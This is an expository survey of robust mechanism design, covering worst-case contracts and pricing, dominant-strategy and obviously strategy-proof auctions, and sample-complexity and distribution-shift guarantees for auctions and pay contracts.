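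A debt contract is no harder to understand than a commission. It has one adjustable number, though calculating it requires details of the known project. Randomising adds nothing here, because no scheme can earn more than 75 when the known project is the only one. Many other fixed contracts perform as well as pure debt. Durandard and colleagues show that a contract is optimal exactly when the firm keeps at least the first 75 of any result and average pay from the known project equals the project's cost. Paying the worker 40 per cent of everything above 75 meets both conditions.

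Kambhampati and colleagues list six other papers on related pay problems in which the best non-random contract is not linear. The linear result therefore depends on one particular description of what the firm doesn't know, although that description covers many situations.

### Random prices for several goods

In Carroll's model, a seller of several goods posts a fixed price for each, but knows exactly how buyers' values for each good are distributed. In *Robustly Optimal Mechanisms for Selling Multiple Goods*, Che and Zhong (2021) assume instead that the seller knows only the average value of each good and a measure of spread, such as the variance, for the total value of each group of goods. The seller gets the best guarantee by selling each group as a bundle, at a random price drawn independently of the other bundles' prices.

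In the earlier example, half of buyers valued the good at $10 and the rest at $30, so its value averaged $20 with a standard deviation of $10. A seller who knew these values exactly earned $15 per buyer. If the seller knows only the average and the standard deviation, the best fixed price is $10, which guarantees $5 per buyer because half of buyers may value the good at slightly less than $10. Any fixed price has this weakness, since many buyers may value the good at slightly less than the price. Che and Zhong's formulas give a random price between about $8.20 and $34.60, which guarantees about $8.20 per buyer.

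Which goods to bundle also depends on what the seller knows. If the seller knows the distribution of values for each good but not how they are correlated, separate sales are best, as in Carroll's theorem. If the seller knows only the distribution of the total value, a single bundle is best. For example, a seller may know that every buyer values two goods at $40 in total, but not how much each good contributes. A $40 bundle always sells, but if the goods are priced separately at $20 each, a buyer who values them unequally buys only one.

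Deb and Roesler (2021), in *Multi-Dimensional Screening*, also find that the seller does best with a single bundle at a random price. Their seller knows the distribution of buyers' true values, which treats all the goods alike, but not how much a buyer has learned about those values before buying. Deb and Roesler also consider a seller who finds out how the buyer learns before setting terms. If the buyer learns in the way that benefits the buyer most, a fixed price for the bundle is optimal and earns the seller the same profit. The seller therefore needs a random price only when committing first. Deb and Roesler suggest that their result partly explains why services such as Netflix and Spotify sell bundles. Those services post fixed prices, however, so their practice supports the result on bundling but not the one on random pricing.

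Random prices are easier to publish than random pay. Che and Zhong point out that a seller can replace the random price with a menu of lotteries, each with a payment and a chance of receiving the goods. In Hartline's example, a buyer who values the item at $10 would choose to pay $1.78 for a 59 per cent chance of getting it. The seller can print the menu in advance and hold the draw last, which removes the timing problem. Anyone can then check the terms, but the menu must have a separate line for every possible value, and buyers still have to trust the draw.

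### Breaking ties between worst-case rules

When many rules share the best guarantee, a designer may hope a further criterion will pick out a simple one. Dropping every rule that another rule matches or beats in all situations does not always narrow the choice, and Durandard and colleagues report that all their tied contracts survive this test. Kambhampati (2026), in *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms*, proposes a stricter criterion, proper robustness. A rule that meets it has the best worst outcome and, among the rules that tie, the best second-worst outcome, and so on.

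Proper robustness rejects the simplest rule in a problem with two types of buyer. Suppose one type values each unit of quality at $1 and the other at $2, and a product of quality q costs q²/2 to make. The highest profit the seller can guarantee is $0.50, by offering the low type a product of quality 1 for $1. The seller can sell that product to everyone, or offer the high type any quality up to 3 at a suitable price, without lowering the guarantee. Proper robustness selects a menu with a second product, of quality 2 at $3, which earns $1 from the high type.

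In auctions, the criterion selects a simpler rule. The highest bidder wins the item and pays a price between the second-highest bid and the next step up. As the steps shrink, this rule becomes the second-price auction, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid.

For public goods, the criterion leads to a lottery. Suppose a firm can build something for 5, and each of ten people values it at either 1 or 0. Under Kambhampati's formula, the firm always builds if all ten want it, but the chance falls to 50 per cent if nine do and 22 per cent if eight do, even though the benefit of 8 exceeds the cost of 5. In larger groups, the chance of building falls towards zero unless nearly everyone wants the good. Building less often when some people don't want the good lets the firm charge more when everyone does, and it would otherwise lose money in that case.

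Breaking ties this way favors rules that earn more profit in the next-worst situations, and any simplicity is a by-product. Kambhampati describes an alternative from Dworczak and Pavan's work on what information to disclose. Their designer first finds the rules with the best guarantee and then uses a best-guess model to choose among them, so an error in that model cannot lower the guarantee. A designer could instead use readability at the second step. The firm whose worker searches, for example, could choose whichever of its debt-like contracts is easiest to explain and would still be guaranteed 75.

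## Rules that do not depend on what participants believe

In an auction where the winner pays her own bid, a bidder who values a painting at $20 might offer $11 if she thinks her only rival will bid no more than $10, and $17 if she expects him to bid higher. To predict revenue, the seller has to predict what bidders believe about one another. The seller's model of these beliefs is likely to be weak, because sales records contain only bids and prices. One solution is a rule under which bidders' beliefs about one another don't affect how they should bid.

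### The second-price auction

In a second-price auction, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Economists usually credit it to William Vickrey, who analysed it in 1961, but according to Li's survey, stamp sellers used it as early as 1893.

Bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy. Suppose a bidder values the item at v and the highest rival bid is b, which can be any amount.

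- If b is below v, a bid of v wins and gains v − b. Any other bid above b gains exactly the same, and a bid of b or less gains no more.
- If b is above v, a bid of v loses and gains nothing. The only way to change that is to bid b or more, and winning would then cost her b − v.
- If b equals v, winning and losing are both worth nothing to her.

In a second-price auction, a bidder's bid determines whether she wins but not the price she pays, so she has no reason to bid below her value. This result doesn't depend on the distribution of values or on anyone's beliefs, so errors about beliefs add nothing to the model gap.

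The seller gives up some revenue in return for this freedom. According to Hartline, when n bidders' values are drawn independently from the same well-behaved distribution, the second-price auction earns at least 1 − 1/n of what the best auction would earn for a seller who knew the distribution. The bound is half with two bidders and nine-tenths with ten.

### Side payments that take everything

Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed in papers of 1985 and 1988 that a seller who uses bidders' beliefs, instead of ignoring them, can often take all of the bidders' gains if their values are correlated. *Detectability, Duality, and Surplus Extraction* (2019) credits these papers with starting this line of research.

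Suppose two bidders each value an item at $10 or $20, with equal chances, and the seller thinks a bidder's rival has the same value as she does with probability 0.8. In a second-price auction, a bidder with a value of $10 never gains anything. A bidder with a value of $20 gains $10 if the rival's value is $10, which is worth $2 on average. To take that $2, the seller adds a fee F if the rival reports $20, and a payment P to the bidder if the rival reports $10:

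0.2F − 0.8P = 0 (for a bidder with a value of $10)

0.8F − 0.2P = 2 (for a bidder with a value of $20)

The solution is F = 8/3 and P = 2/3. Neither amount depends on the bidder's own bid, so truthful bidding is still best for anyone who takes part. The seller now collects $16 on average instead of $14. The higher of the two values also averages $16, so the bidders keep nothing on average.

The scheme has no slack, however. If the true probability differs from 0.8 and the bidders know it, their expected gains are:

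| True chance that the rival has the same value | Bidder with a value of $10 | Bidder with a value of $20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −$0.67 | +$2.67 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | +$0.33 | −$1.33 |

If the true figure is 0.6, the low-value bidders stay out, and if it is 0.9, the high-value bidders do. Any error in either direction drives away one group. Suppose the true figure is 0.6, and the seller sets a minimum price of $10 and waives the side payments for a bidder who turns up alone. Revenue then averages $11.60, less than the $13 from a plain second-price auction.

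The fee and payment grow as the correlation weakens. If the probability were 0.51, the fee would be about $125 and the payment about $120, for an item worth at most $20. *Optimal Auctions for Correlated Buyers with Sampling* (2014) reports that critics attribute the result to an unrealistic combination of assumptions, namely that bidders care only about averages and that both they and the seller know the distribution exactly. *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* (2018) shows that variants of the scheme can still take the bidders' entire surplus if the uncertainty about beliefs is small enough. But a designer who uses such a variant knows which beliefs are possible, while the seller in the example is wrongly certain that the probability is 0.8.

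A designer could also learn participants' beliefs while the mechanism runs. In *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design*, Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025) consider tasks such as image labelling, where nobody can check the right answer and pay depends on how workers' reports compare. Pay based on a wrong estimate of how reports are correlated can reward lying or guessing, which corrupts the data the designer is learning from. The paper's mechanism adds a safety margin for estimation error and narrows it as reports come in, which keeps reporting truthful with high probability. The authors assume that the pattern of correlation never changes, so the margin covers only sampling error. A second-price seller needs no such margin, because truthful bidding remains best even if the seller chooses a poor reserve price (the minimum at which the item will sell).

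### When a designer should insist on dominant strategies

Bergemann and Morris asked what a designer can achieve whatever participants believe, including what they believe about one another's beliefs. Their answer uses ex post equilibrium, in which each participant does best by telling the truth as long as the others do, even if she learns all their information. If the designer wants one particular outcome for each combination of participants' information, a mechanism can deliver it under all beliefs only if truth-telling has this property. If a participant could gain by lying against one combination of her rivals' information, she would lie whenever she felt certain of that combination, so truth-telling must be best against every combination. If each participant also knows her own value, and nothing the others know would change it, truthful reporting is a dominant strategy.

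The equivalence can fail when the designer would accept any of several outcomes, because beliefs can then help determine which one occurs. It can also fail when payments among participants must balance.

A seller who wants revenue has no fixed outcome in mind, so this theorem does not settle which auction to run. *Foundations of Dominant-Strategy Mechanisms* (Chung and Ely 2007) studies this case. Chung and Ely point out that theorists had restricted themselves to simple mechanisms with little proof that the best detail-free mechanism would be simple. Their seller has an estimate of how values are distributed but no idea what bidders believe, and judges each mechanism by its average revenue under the beliefs that make that revenue lowest. For single-item auctions, they found conditions under which the best dominant-strategy mechanism has the highest worst-case average revenue of any mechanism.

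The two-bidder example shows how this can happen. Suppose the seller is right that values match with probability 0.8 but does not know what the bidders believe. If bids can only be $10 or $20 and a coin toss settles ties, the best dominant-strategy rule charges $15 when a bid of $20 beats a bid of $10. The winner then gains $5, the same as her expected gain from bidding $10 and tossing the coin. This rule earns the seller $15 on average, whatever the bidders believe.

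Now suppose high-value bidders believe the 0.8 figure, while low-value bidders think the rival is equally likely to have either value. The seller collects any side payment attached to a $10 bid from low-value bidders, but the payment also changes what high-value bidders will pay to avoid bidding $10 themselves. Across both groups, the rival is equally likely to have either value, as low-value bidders believe. So a side payment that they would accept brings in nothing on average, and no mechanism earns more than $15.

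Tilman Börgers objected, in *(No) foundations of dominant-strategy mechanisms* (2017), that a best worst case is not enough to justify a rule, because another mechanism may do at least as well under all beliefs and better under some. For example, in an auction with three bidders, the seller could let the first two bet with each other on what the third will bid, and take a small commission. The bets give nobody a reason to bid differently in the auction. The seller earns as much as before if the first two agree about the third, and more if they disagree enough to bet. Few public agencies would want to allow such bets, but they would have to reject them for reasons of taste or law, because the worst-case criterion does not rule them out.

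Chen and Jiangtao Li (2018) extended Chung and Ely's result beyond single-item auctions in *Revisiting the foundations of dominant-strategy mechanisms*. Their condition requires, roughly, that a participant is always tempted to misreport in the same direction, such as towards the next lower value, whatever the others report. Li and Dworczak (2020) note in *Are Simple Mechanisms Optimal when Agents are Unsophisticated?* that Yamashita and Zhu asked the same question about settings in which one participant's information affects what the item is worth to another.

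*Robust Procurement* (2025) addresses Börgers's objection for a buyer facing a supplier. It proves that whenever a standard contract with a minimum quantity has the best guarantee, it is also undominated, meaning that no other mechanism always does at least as well and sometimes does better. It also shows that any mechanism that dominates a rule with the best guarantee must have the best guarantee too. A designer can therefore meet the objection without giving up any of the guarantee, by choosing carefully among the rules that tie for the best one.

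### Seeing that honesty is safe

A dominant strategy helps the designer only if participants can find it. Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, proposed a test for whether it is easy to find. At the first point where the truthful strategy and an alternative call for different actions, the worst possible result of the truthful strategy must be at least as good as the best possible result of the alternative. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if this condition always holds.

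An ascending clock auction passes. The price rises in steps of $1, each bidder stays or quits for good, and the last one left wins at the price where the clock stopped. For a bidder with a value of $20:

| Where she decides | Truthful choice | Its worst result | Departure | Its best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock at $12 | Stay, up to $20 | 0 | Quit now | 0 |
| Clock at $21 | Quit | 0 | Stay | 0 |
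| Sealed second-price bid | Bid $20 | 0 | Bid $25 | Gain of $20 |

The first row holds at every price up to $20, because the worst she can do by staying is gain nothing, which is also all she can get by quitting. Above $20, she can win only at a loss. The sealed bid fails because the best outcome of bidding $25, winning the item for nothing, is better than the worst outcome of bidding $20, which is losing. Those outcomes come from different rival bids. Against any given rival bid, $25 never does better than $20, but she has to compare the two case by case to see this. Laboratory subjects make fewer mistakes with the clock, and so do AI agents, as Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) found in *Engineering Simplicity*.

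Li proved that a strategy is obviously dominant exactly when people can recognise it as dominant while knowing only which results each action might lead to, not which result it would give in each case. Participants can therefore check the advice "bid honestly" without knowing how the designer handles everyone else's bids. This mattered in the US incentive auction, where the software that set the prices was too complex for most bidders to check.

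The clock also limits what the auctioneer can get away with. In a sealed second-price auction, an auctioneer who sees a top bid of $20 can invent a rival bid of $19.99. With a clock, an auctioneer who invents a rival does not know how far the last real bidder will go, and may lose the sale. Akbarpour and Li (2017), in *Credible Auctions*, proved that among revenue-maximising auctions where only winners pay, the ascending auction is the only strategy-proof one in which the auctioneer never gains from cheating undetectably. (They assume similar bidders with independent values.)

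### Limits of obvious simplicity

Many useful rules have no obviously strategy-proof version. For instance, a match between students and schools is stable if no student and school would both prefer each other to what they got. The standard way to find a stable match is deferred acceptance, in which students apply to schools in order of preference and each school provisionally keeps the applicants it ranks highest. Truthful ranking is a dominant strategy for students, but Ashlagi and Gonczarowski (2015), in *Stable matching mechanisms are not obviously strategy-proof*, proved that in general no way of asking students for their preferences makes truthfulness obviously dominant.

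The proof uses only three students, A, B and C, and three schools with one place each. School X ranks the students A, B, C; school Y ranks them B, C, A; and school Z ranks them C, A, B. Suppose A is the first student to face a question that matters, and her answer must reveal whether her list is Y, X, Z (her true list) or Z, Y, X.

- If she tells the truth, C may also apply to Y and take the place, which leaves A at X, her second choice.
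- If she lies and applies to Z, then C, after losing X to B, may push her out of Z. She then applies to Y and gets her first choice.

The worst result of honesty is therefore worse than the best result of lying, even though lying never helps her against any given lists from B and C. The set-up is symmetrical, so the same problem arises whichever student goes first. An obvious version exists if the schools' rankings are similar enough. For example, when all schools rank students identically, students can choose in that order. In large markets with random rankings, an obvious version almost never exists. Ashlagi and Gonczarowski conclude that better explanations may not prevent mistakes, and that participants have to trust the advice they get.

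Dominant strategies can also conflict with openness. On a site such as eBay, bidders arrive at different times. In *As-If Dominant Strategy Mechanisms*, Nagel and Saitto (2025) note that truthful bidding is dominant there only if the site hides all earlier bids. Otherwise rivals could react to the bids they see, and a high early bid might provoke them. Yet eBay shows every bid except the current highest. Nagel and Saitto show that a site cannot reveal more than this if truthful bidding is to look dominant to bidders who ignore such reactions and to be best for sophisticated bidders when the others bid truthfully. A designer who wants the public to see how a sale is going may have to accept this weaker property instead of true dominance.

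A simple rule is not always best for the designer, even when participants are confused. Li and Dworczak change the clock auction so that a bidder may jump to a higher price. If her rival would have quit at $10 and she jumps to $15, the seller gains $5. If nobody jumps, the seller loses nothing. In their stronger example, a platform arranges a trade between two dealers, either of whom might end up as the buyer. The best obviously strategy-proof mechanism earns 0.20 on average, and the best strategy-proof one earns 0.27. A more confusing sequence of offers earns 0.33 however a confused dealer responds, but that dealer may lose money. Li and Dworczak do not account for the mental effort of taking part.

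### Errors that remain

All these rules guard against errors about beliefs, and the obviously strategy-proof ones also guard against some errors in reasoning. They give much less protection against errors about values. A bidder who knows only that a house is worth between $300,000 and $350,000 to her has no dominant strategy, since she cannot rule out any bid in that range, as *Knightian Analysis of the Vickrey Mechanism* (2014) shows. The proof that truthful bidding is dominant also assumes that a rival's information would not change her own valuation. This assumption fails for drilling rights, because a rival's survey may reveal how much oil there is. Chung and Ely (2019), in *Efficient and Dominance Solvable Auctions with Interdependent Valuations*, note that generalised versions of Vickrey's auction can still reward truthful reports in such cases, but usually honesty is best only if the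 others are honest too.

The designer's own estimates also matter. In the example with two bidders, a seller who overestimates demand and sets a reserve price of $20 collects $12 on average, compared with $14 without a reserve. A seller who underestimates the cost of supplying the item will sell it at a loss, even if every bid is truthful.

Bidders can also collude through side payments. In an obviously strategy-proof mechanism, no group can make every member better off by departing from honesty, but Li's model leaves out payments between bidders after the auction. If two bidders both value an item at $20, one can quit at once, let the other win for almost nothing, and collect $10 later. Levin and Peck (2019) recount the long history of such bidding rings. Nagel and Saitto warn that showing more bids may help these rings where the same firms meet repeatedly, as in government procurement.

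### What truthful reporting can cost

Requiring dominant strategies is especially restrictive when one seller faces one buyer. If the designer cannot subsidise the trade and neither side may lose by taking part, the only dominant-strategy mechanisms are posted prices, which the designer sets without using either side's private information. At a posted price of $15, a seller with a cost of $5 and a buyer with a value of $12 cannot trade.

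Börgers and Li (2018), in *Strategically Simple Mechanisms*, therefore suggest a weaker standard. A mechanism is strategically simple if each participant can find her best choice using only her beliefs about the others' preferences and her certainty that they are rational. She never has to consider what they believe about her. If the $15 is only a cap, which the seller may lower before the buyer decides, the mechanism meets this standard. The seller might cut the price to $10 and make the sale, and every trade that would have happened at $15 still happens.

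An auction in which both sides submit offers at once fails the test. The seller wants to ask slightly less than the buyer will bid, but the buyer's bid depends on what the buyer expects the seller to ask, and so on without end. Börgers and Li prove that in trade between two people, the strategically simple mechanisms are those in which one side proposes terms and the other accepts or refuses.

Hartline measures what a designer loses by considering only mechanisms in which people report their values truthfully. Theorists usually accept this restriction because of the revelation principle, under which a designer can replace any mechanism with a truthful one by working out what each person would have done and doing it for them. But a designer who does not know the participants' beliefs cannot work that out. The revelation gap is the fraction of the best possible worst-case ratio that this designer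 loses by requiring truthful reports.

In trade between two people, one simple rule is to toss a coin to decide who makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. No mechanism would give the proposer more on average than making that offer does, so each side, when it proposes, gets at least as much as it would from the best mechanism a fully informed designer could choose. Each side proposes half the time, so the coin toss secures at least half of that mechanism's total gains.

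A mechanism that must make truthful reporting optimal for all beliefs cannot guarantee any positive probability of trade. Suppose that trade takes place with probability at least r whenever the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost, and take a pair with a cost of $5 and a value of $15 who trade with probability exactly r. The buyer could report a value just above $5, still trade with probability at least r, and pay barely more than $5, so an honest report must give her an expected gain of at least $10 × r. By the same argument, the seller must also expect at least $10 × r. Together they must expect at least $20 × r, but their trade produces only $10 × r on average, so r must be zero.

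The coin toss is easy to explain and requires no estimates from the designer, but it relies on the proposer to know the other side's likely values and make the best offer. The traders, rather than the designer, therefore need a good model, which makes sense where they know their market better, as sellers on eBay often do. In theory, a designer could also ask participants to report the whole distribution of values and check their answers against one another. Hartline regards this possibility as a defect of the model.

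The gap is smaller when a seller has seen one value drawn at random from the same distribution as the buyer's. The seller can ask the buyer to agree, before seeing that number, to pay 82.4 per cent of it. The buyer, who knows the distribution, accepts if her value is above 82.4 per cent of the average. For a common class of distributions, this guarantees at least 77 per cent of the revenue that a fully informed seller could earn, while no truthful-report mechanism can guarantee more than 65 per cent.

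## What learning theory guarantees for rules fitted to data

Even when bidders tell the truth, a seller must still set numbers such as the reserve price, usually based on past bids. Learning theory studies how far a rule chosen from a sample can fall short of the best rule in its class. It gives a precise reason to prefer simple rules, but only as protection against sampling error.

### Overfitting a reserve price

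Suppose one bidder turns up for each item, so she either pays the reserve price or leaves. Bidders' values are spread evenly between $10 and $20. The best price is $10, which every bidder accepts, but the seller doesn't know this. The seller has only five past bids, all truthful: $11 on a Monday, $13 on a Tuesday, $14 on a Wednesday, $17 on a Thursday and $19 on a Friday.

If the seller wants a single price, $11 looks best because it would have sold all five items. If the price can differ by weekday, the best choice on these records is to charge what each day's bidder offered.

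| Rule | Average revenue on the five past bids | Average revenue from future bidders |
|---|---|---|
| One price, $11 | $11.00 | $9.90 |
| A price for each weekday | $14.80 | $6.88 |

The weekday prices overfit, which means they match accidents of the sample. A price of $19 on Fridays turns away nine bidders in ten. Weekday prices can all be set to the same amount, so the best set of them is at least as good as the best single price, but five bids are too few to find it. With thousands of bids, the seller would end up close to $10 with either weekday prices or a single price.

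### Pseudo-dimension

Learning theorists use pseudo-dimension to measure how easily a class of rules overfits. The class shatters a set of bids if one can set a revenue target for each bid so that, for every way of dividing the bids into two groups, some rule in the class meets every target in the first group and misses every target in the second. The pseudo-dimension is the size of the largest set of bids that the class can shatter.

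A single price can shatter two bids. Take bids of $10 and $15, with targets of $4 and $8:

| Price | Bid of $10, target $4 | Bid of $15, target $8 |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | met | missed |
| $9 | met | met |
| $12 | missed | met |
| $20 | missed | missed |

A single price cannot shatter three bids. A price meets a bid's target if it is at least the target and no more than the bid. As the price rises from zero, it starts and stops meeting each target once, so there are six changes and at most seven patterns of targets met and missed. The price misses every target in both the first and last patterns, so at most six patterns are different, and shattering three bids requires eight. The pseudo-dimension of a single price is therefore 2, and for five separate weekday prices it is 10.

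Suppose revenue always lies between 0 and H, and d is the pseudo-dimension of the class. A standard theorem gives the number of samples that is enough to estimate the average revenue of every rule in the class to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ:

samples needed ≈ (H/ε)² × [d × ln(H/ε) + ln(1/δ)], up to a constant

In the loss inequality, this keeps the model gap below ε, so the rule that does best on the sample earns at most 2ε less than the best rule in its class. Morgenstern and Roughgarden (2015) brought this measure into auction design in *The Pseudo-Dimension of Near-Optimal Auctions*. They point out that earlier work on simple auctions had mostly left "simple" undefined.

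### Adding thresholds to an auction

For a broad family of well-behaved distributions, Richard Cole and Tim Roughgarden had already proved upper and lower bounds on the number of samples a seller needs to find a nearly optimal auction for one item. Both bounds grow polynomially with the number of bidders and with 1/ε. They derived these bounds from scratch for this problem, whereas Morgenstern and Roughgarden showed how to derive such bounds for many kinds of auction from standard learning theory.

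When bidders' values come from different distributions, the auction with the highest expected revenue does not always sell to the highest bidder. It adjusts each bid by an amount that depends on that bidder's distribution, and the highest adjusted bid wins if it is positive. The seller therefore needs a curve for each bidder that maps bids to adjusted bids. A t-level auction replaces each curve with t thresholds. A bidder's level is the number of her thresholds that her bid reaches. The bidder with the highest level wins, a fixed order settles ties, and the winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won.

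Morgenstern and Roughgarden give an example with three bidders and four thresholds each. Suppose ties go to A before B and to B before C, and the bids are as follows:

| Bidder | Thresholds | Bid | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2, $4, $6, $8 | $5 | 2 |
| B | $1.50, $5, $9, $10 | $7 | 2 |
| C | $1.70, $3.90, $6, $7 | $6.50 | 3 |

C wins even though B bid more. C pays $6 because a lower bid would have dropped her to level 2, where she loses ties. Truthful bidding is a dominant strategy for any choice of thresholds.

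If each bidder has one threshold, the seller in effect offers the item to the bidders in a fixed order, with a separate price for each. More thresholds let the auction approximate the optimal one more closely. With n bidders and t thresholds per bidder, the pseudo-dimension is at most of order nt × log(nt), which is only a logarithmic factor more than the total number of thresholds.

The proof counts the possible patterns of met and missed targets across m past auctions. The relative order of the nt thresholds and nm bids determines who wins each auction and which threshold sets the price, and there are at most (nm + nt)^(2nt) such orders. Within each order, moving a threshold changes revenue only in the auctions where it sets the price, so each order allows at most m^(nt) patterns. The total therefore grows only polynomially with m, but shattering m auctions requires 2^m patterns, so m cannot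 be large.

If bidders' values are independent and lie between 1 and H, about 1/ε + ln(H)/ln(1 + ε) thresholds per bidder are enough to earn at least 1 − ε of the optimal revenue. Combining this with the bound on pseudo-dimension gives a sample size of about H²n/ε³ for n bidders, ignoring constants and logarithms. For five bidders whose values lie between $1 and $10, reaching 90 per cent of the optimum takes about 34 thresholds per bidder and 500,000 past auctions. Reaching 95 per cent takes about 67 thresholds per bidder and four million auctions. These figures only show how the bound scales, and a seller might need far fewer auctions.

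With a fixed amount of data, as the number of thresholds t increases, the loss from restriction falls roughly in proportion to 1/t, but the bound on sampling error grows in proportion to √t. The best t therefore grows with the cube root of the sample size, so a seller needs eight times as much data to justify twice as many thresholds.

Cole and Roughgarden's lower bounds limit how simple a nearly optimal class can be. They imply that any class able to guarantee 1 − ε of the optimum must have a pseudo-dimension that grows with the number of bidders. Chenghao Guo, Zhiyi Huang and Xinzhi Zhang later largely settled how much data single-item auctions need, with upper and lower bounds that match except for logarithmic factors. Computation is a separate problem, and Morgenstern and Roughgarden's method of picking the best t-level auction on the sample is not computationally efficient.

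### Learning a contract from a sample of workers

Dütting, Feldman and colleagues (2024) ask the same question about pay in *The Pseudo-Dimension of Contracts*. A firm offers one contract to a population of workers who differ in their costs and in what their actions can produce. Each sample fully describes one worker, including every action she could take. There are n possible actions and m possible outcomes, the most valuable of which is worth 1.

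The table gives the leading terms for an error of 0.05, 95 per cent confidence and 50 outcomes. It omits constants and logarithms of 1/ε and m. At these values, 1/ε² is 400 and ln(1/δ) is about 3.

| Contracts allowed | Pseudo-dimension, roughly | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | log n | 400 × 3 ≈ 1,200 |
| Any payment from 0 to 1 for each outcome | m log n | 400 × (50 + 3) ≈ 21,200 |
| Any nonnegative payment for each outcome | m log n | no finite number is enough |

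A firm needs nearly 18 times as many samples to learn 50 separate payments as to learn one share. Both sample sizes are based on error relative to the best contract in the same class, so the larger sample may still be worth collecting if the best linear contract earns much less than the best flexible one.

Linear contracts have only one adjustable number, the worker's share of output, but their pseudo-dimension grows with the number of actions, n. The firm's profit can jump at every share where the worker switches to another action, and she may switch up to n − 1 times. The firm can avoid this growth by considering only shares that are multiples of 5 per cent, which leaves 21 contracts. Rounding a share up to the next multiple lowers the firm's profit by at most 5 per cent of output, because a worker never produces less on average when her share rises. Shattering k samples requires at least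 2^k different contracts, so the pseudo-dimension of these 21 contracts is at most 4, however many actions there are.

The impossibility in the last row must come from the lack of a cap on payments, which makes H infinite and lets a rare event ruin the firm, since the last two classes have about the same pseudo-dimension. Here is a version of the proof with round numbers.

Suppose a success is worth $100. A worker who coasts succeeds half the time. If she makes an effort that costs her $25, she succeeds almost always, but once in 10,000 times her machine breaks down, which never happens when she coasts. If the firm pays her $250,000 for a breakdown, she gets $25 on average when she works, just enough to cover her effort, and the firm keeps about $75. If the firm pays for success instead, it has to offer a bonus of about $50 to get her to work, which leaves it about $50, no more than it earns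 by paying nothing. The firm can get close to $75 only by paying an enormous sum for breakdowns.

Now suppose that one worker in 1,000 breaks the machine whatever she does. A sample of 1,000 workers has a 37 per cent chance of including none of these workers, and it then looks like a sample from a population without them, where the breakdown payment is best. A firm that adopts the payment loses about $175 per worker on average. The same argument applies to larger samples if breakdowns and destructive workers are both rarer and the payment is larger. Dütting and colleagues prove that no finite sample can guarantee an error below a quarter of the value of a success, at any level of confidence. Capping payments at $100 removes the danger, but costs the firm about $25 per worker if none of them are destructive.

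Even the figure of 21,200 samples depends on the firm seeing everything a worker could have done, whereas an employer normally sees only results. For that case, Dütting and colleagues cite a lower bound by Zhu, Bates, Yang and co-authors, which applies even if all workers are identical, as long as they may have very many possible actions. With 50 outcomes and an error of 0.05, the bound's leading term has 68 digits.

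### When the data come from the wrong population

Rules for choosing whom to treat have similar guarantees. Kitagawa and Tetenov measure the flexibility of a class of treatment rules by its VC dimension, the counterpart of pseudo-dimension for yes-or-no decisions. For example, the class of rules that offer job training to anyone whose weighted sum of age and past earnings exceeds a cutoff has VC dimension 3. The loss from sampling error grows with the square root of this dimension. In *Policy Learning with Observational Data*, Athey and Wager (2021) obtained the same square-root rates in dimension and sample size without a randomised experiment. Their result requires either that the recorded characteristics account for who received treatment or that some other source of variation acts like a lottery. If neither condition holds, more records of the same kind do not help.

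All these guarantees assume that the samples come from the population the rule will apply to. Simulators used to train AI planners can produce unlimited samples, but those samples come from the simulator's population. Suppose a simulator spreads bidders' values evenly between $15 and $30, when they really lie between $10 and $20. After a million simulated bids, the seller sets a price of $15, which earns $7.50 from real bidders. The price based on five real bids earned $9.90.

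A single price is about as simple as a rule can be. It gave no protection here, but it does protect against some other errors. Suppose the simulator is right about Monday to Thursday but wrongly gives Friday's bidders values between $30 and $40. A seller who sets a price for each weekday charges $30 on Fridays, sells nothing that day, and earns $8 on average over the week. A seller limited to one price chooses $11.25 and earns $9.84, because the same price has to serve all five days and the error about Fridays changes it only a little.

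Theorists have also bounded how much a mechanism's performance can fall when the population shifts. One measure of the shift is total variation distance, the largest difference in any event's probability between the two populations. *On the Robustness of Mechanism Design under Total Variation Distance* (2023) builds on the fact that a mechanism's expected performance changes little when this distance is small. If revenue lies between 0 and H and the distance is D, expected revenue changes by at most H × D, as long as people with the same values still bid the same way. This holds for any mechanism, so complexity alone does not make an auction fragile to a small shift.

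Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, study decisions whose losses change smoothly with the data. If a designer picks the decision that does best on the sample, the bound on its loss in a new population includes a term proportional to the distance between that population and the one sampled. More data does not shrink this term, and an example shows that the proportional dependence cannot be improved in general. The designer can instead choose the decision with the smallest worst-case loss over all populations within some distance of the sample. A larger distance protects against larger shifts but makes the decision more cautious. To choose this distance well, the designer needs some information about the shift that the sample cannot provide.

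The loss from a shift also depends on the decision. *Beyond IID* (2022) compares stock ordering, pricing and the choice between renting and buying when past samples come from populations that differ from the future one. Its bounds depend on how that difference interacts with the structure of the problem. For example, a shop that orders 101 newspapers when it can sell 100 wastes only one, while a seller who charges $10.01 when every buyer values the item at $10 sells nothing.

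Some of the data may also be false. If one bid in 100 is a fake bid of $2,000, a price of $2,000 appears to earn $20 per item, but every real bidder would refuse it. In *Robust Learning of Optimal Auctions*, Guo, Jordan and Zampetakis (2021) consider a seller whose estimate of the share of bidders below any given value may be off by up to α, for each bidder's distribution. The seller takes the lowest distribution of values that fits both the data and an assumption about its shape, then runs the optimal auction for that distribution. If bidders value the item more than this distribution implies, the auction earns at least as much.

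For one bidder, the fraction of revenue lost is then of order α if high values are no more common than in an exponential distribution, and of order √α under a weaker assumption. Ignoring constants, these losses are about 1 and 10 per cent when α is 0.01. Guo and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better, and that the task is impossible without any such assumption. For several goods, Brustle, Cai and Daskalakis (2019) show in *Multi-Item Mechanisms without Item-Independence* that a mechanism designed from an approximate distribution earns nearly the optimal revenue under every true distribution close to it. Neither result limits the seller to a simple class of mechanisms, and in the single-item case the protection comes from pessimism about bidders' values.

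*Robust Mechanism Design with Anonymous Information* (2026) shows that a simple rule, a single posted price, gives the best worst-case revenue when the seller knows the distribution of the highest value among the bidders but not how each bidder's values are distributed. An item priced at $15 sells whenever the highest value is at least $15, so the seller can calculate the revenue from what it knows. The result still holds if the seller does not know how many bidders there are or how their values are correlated. A second-price auction with that price as its reserve does at least as well where the seller can run one. A t-level auction needs thresholds for each bidder, which this seller has no information to set.

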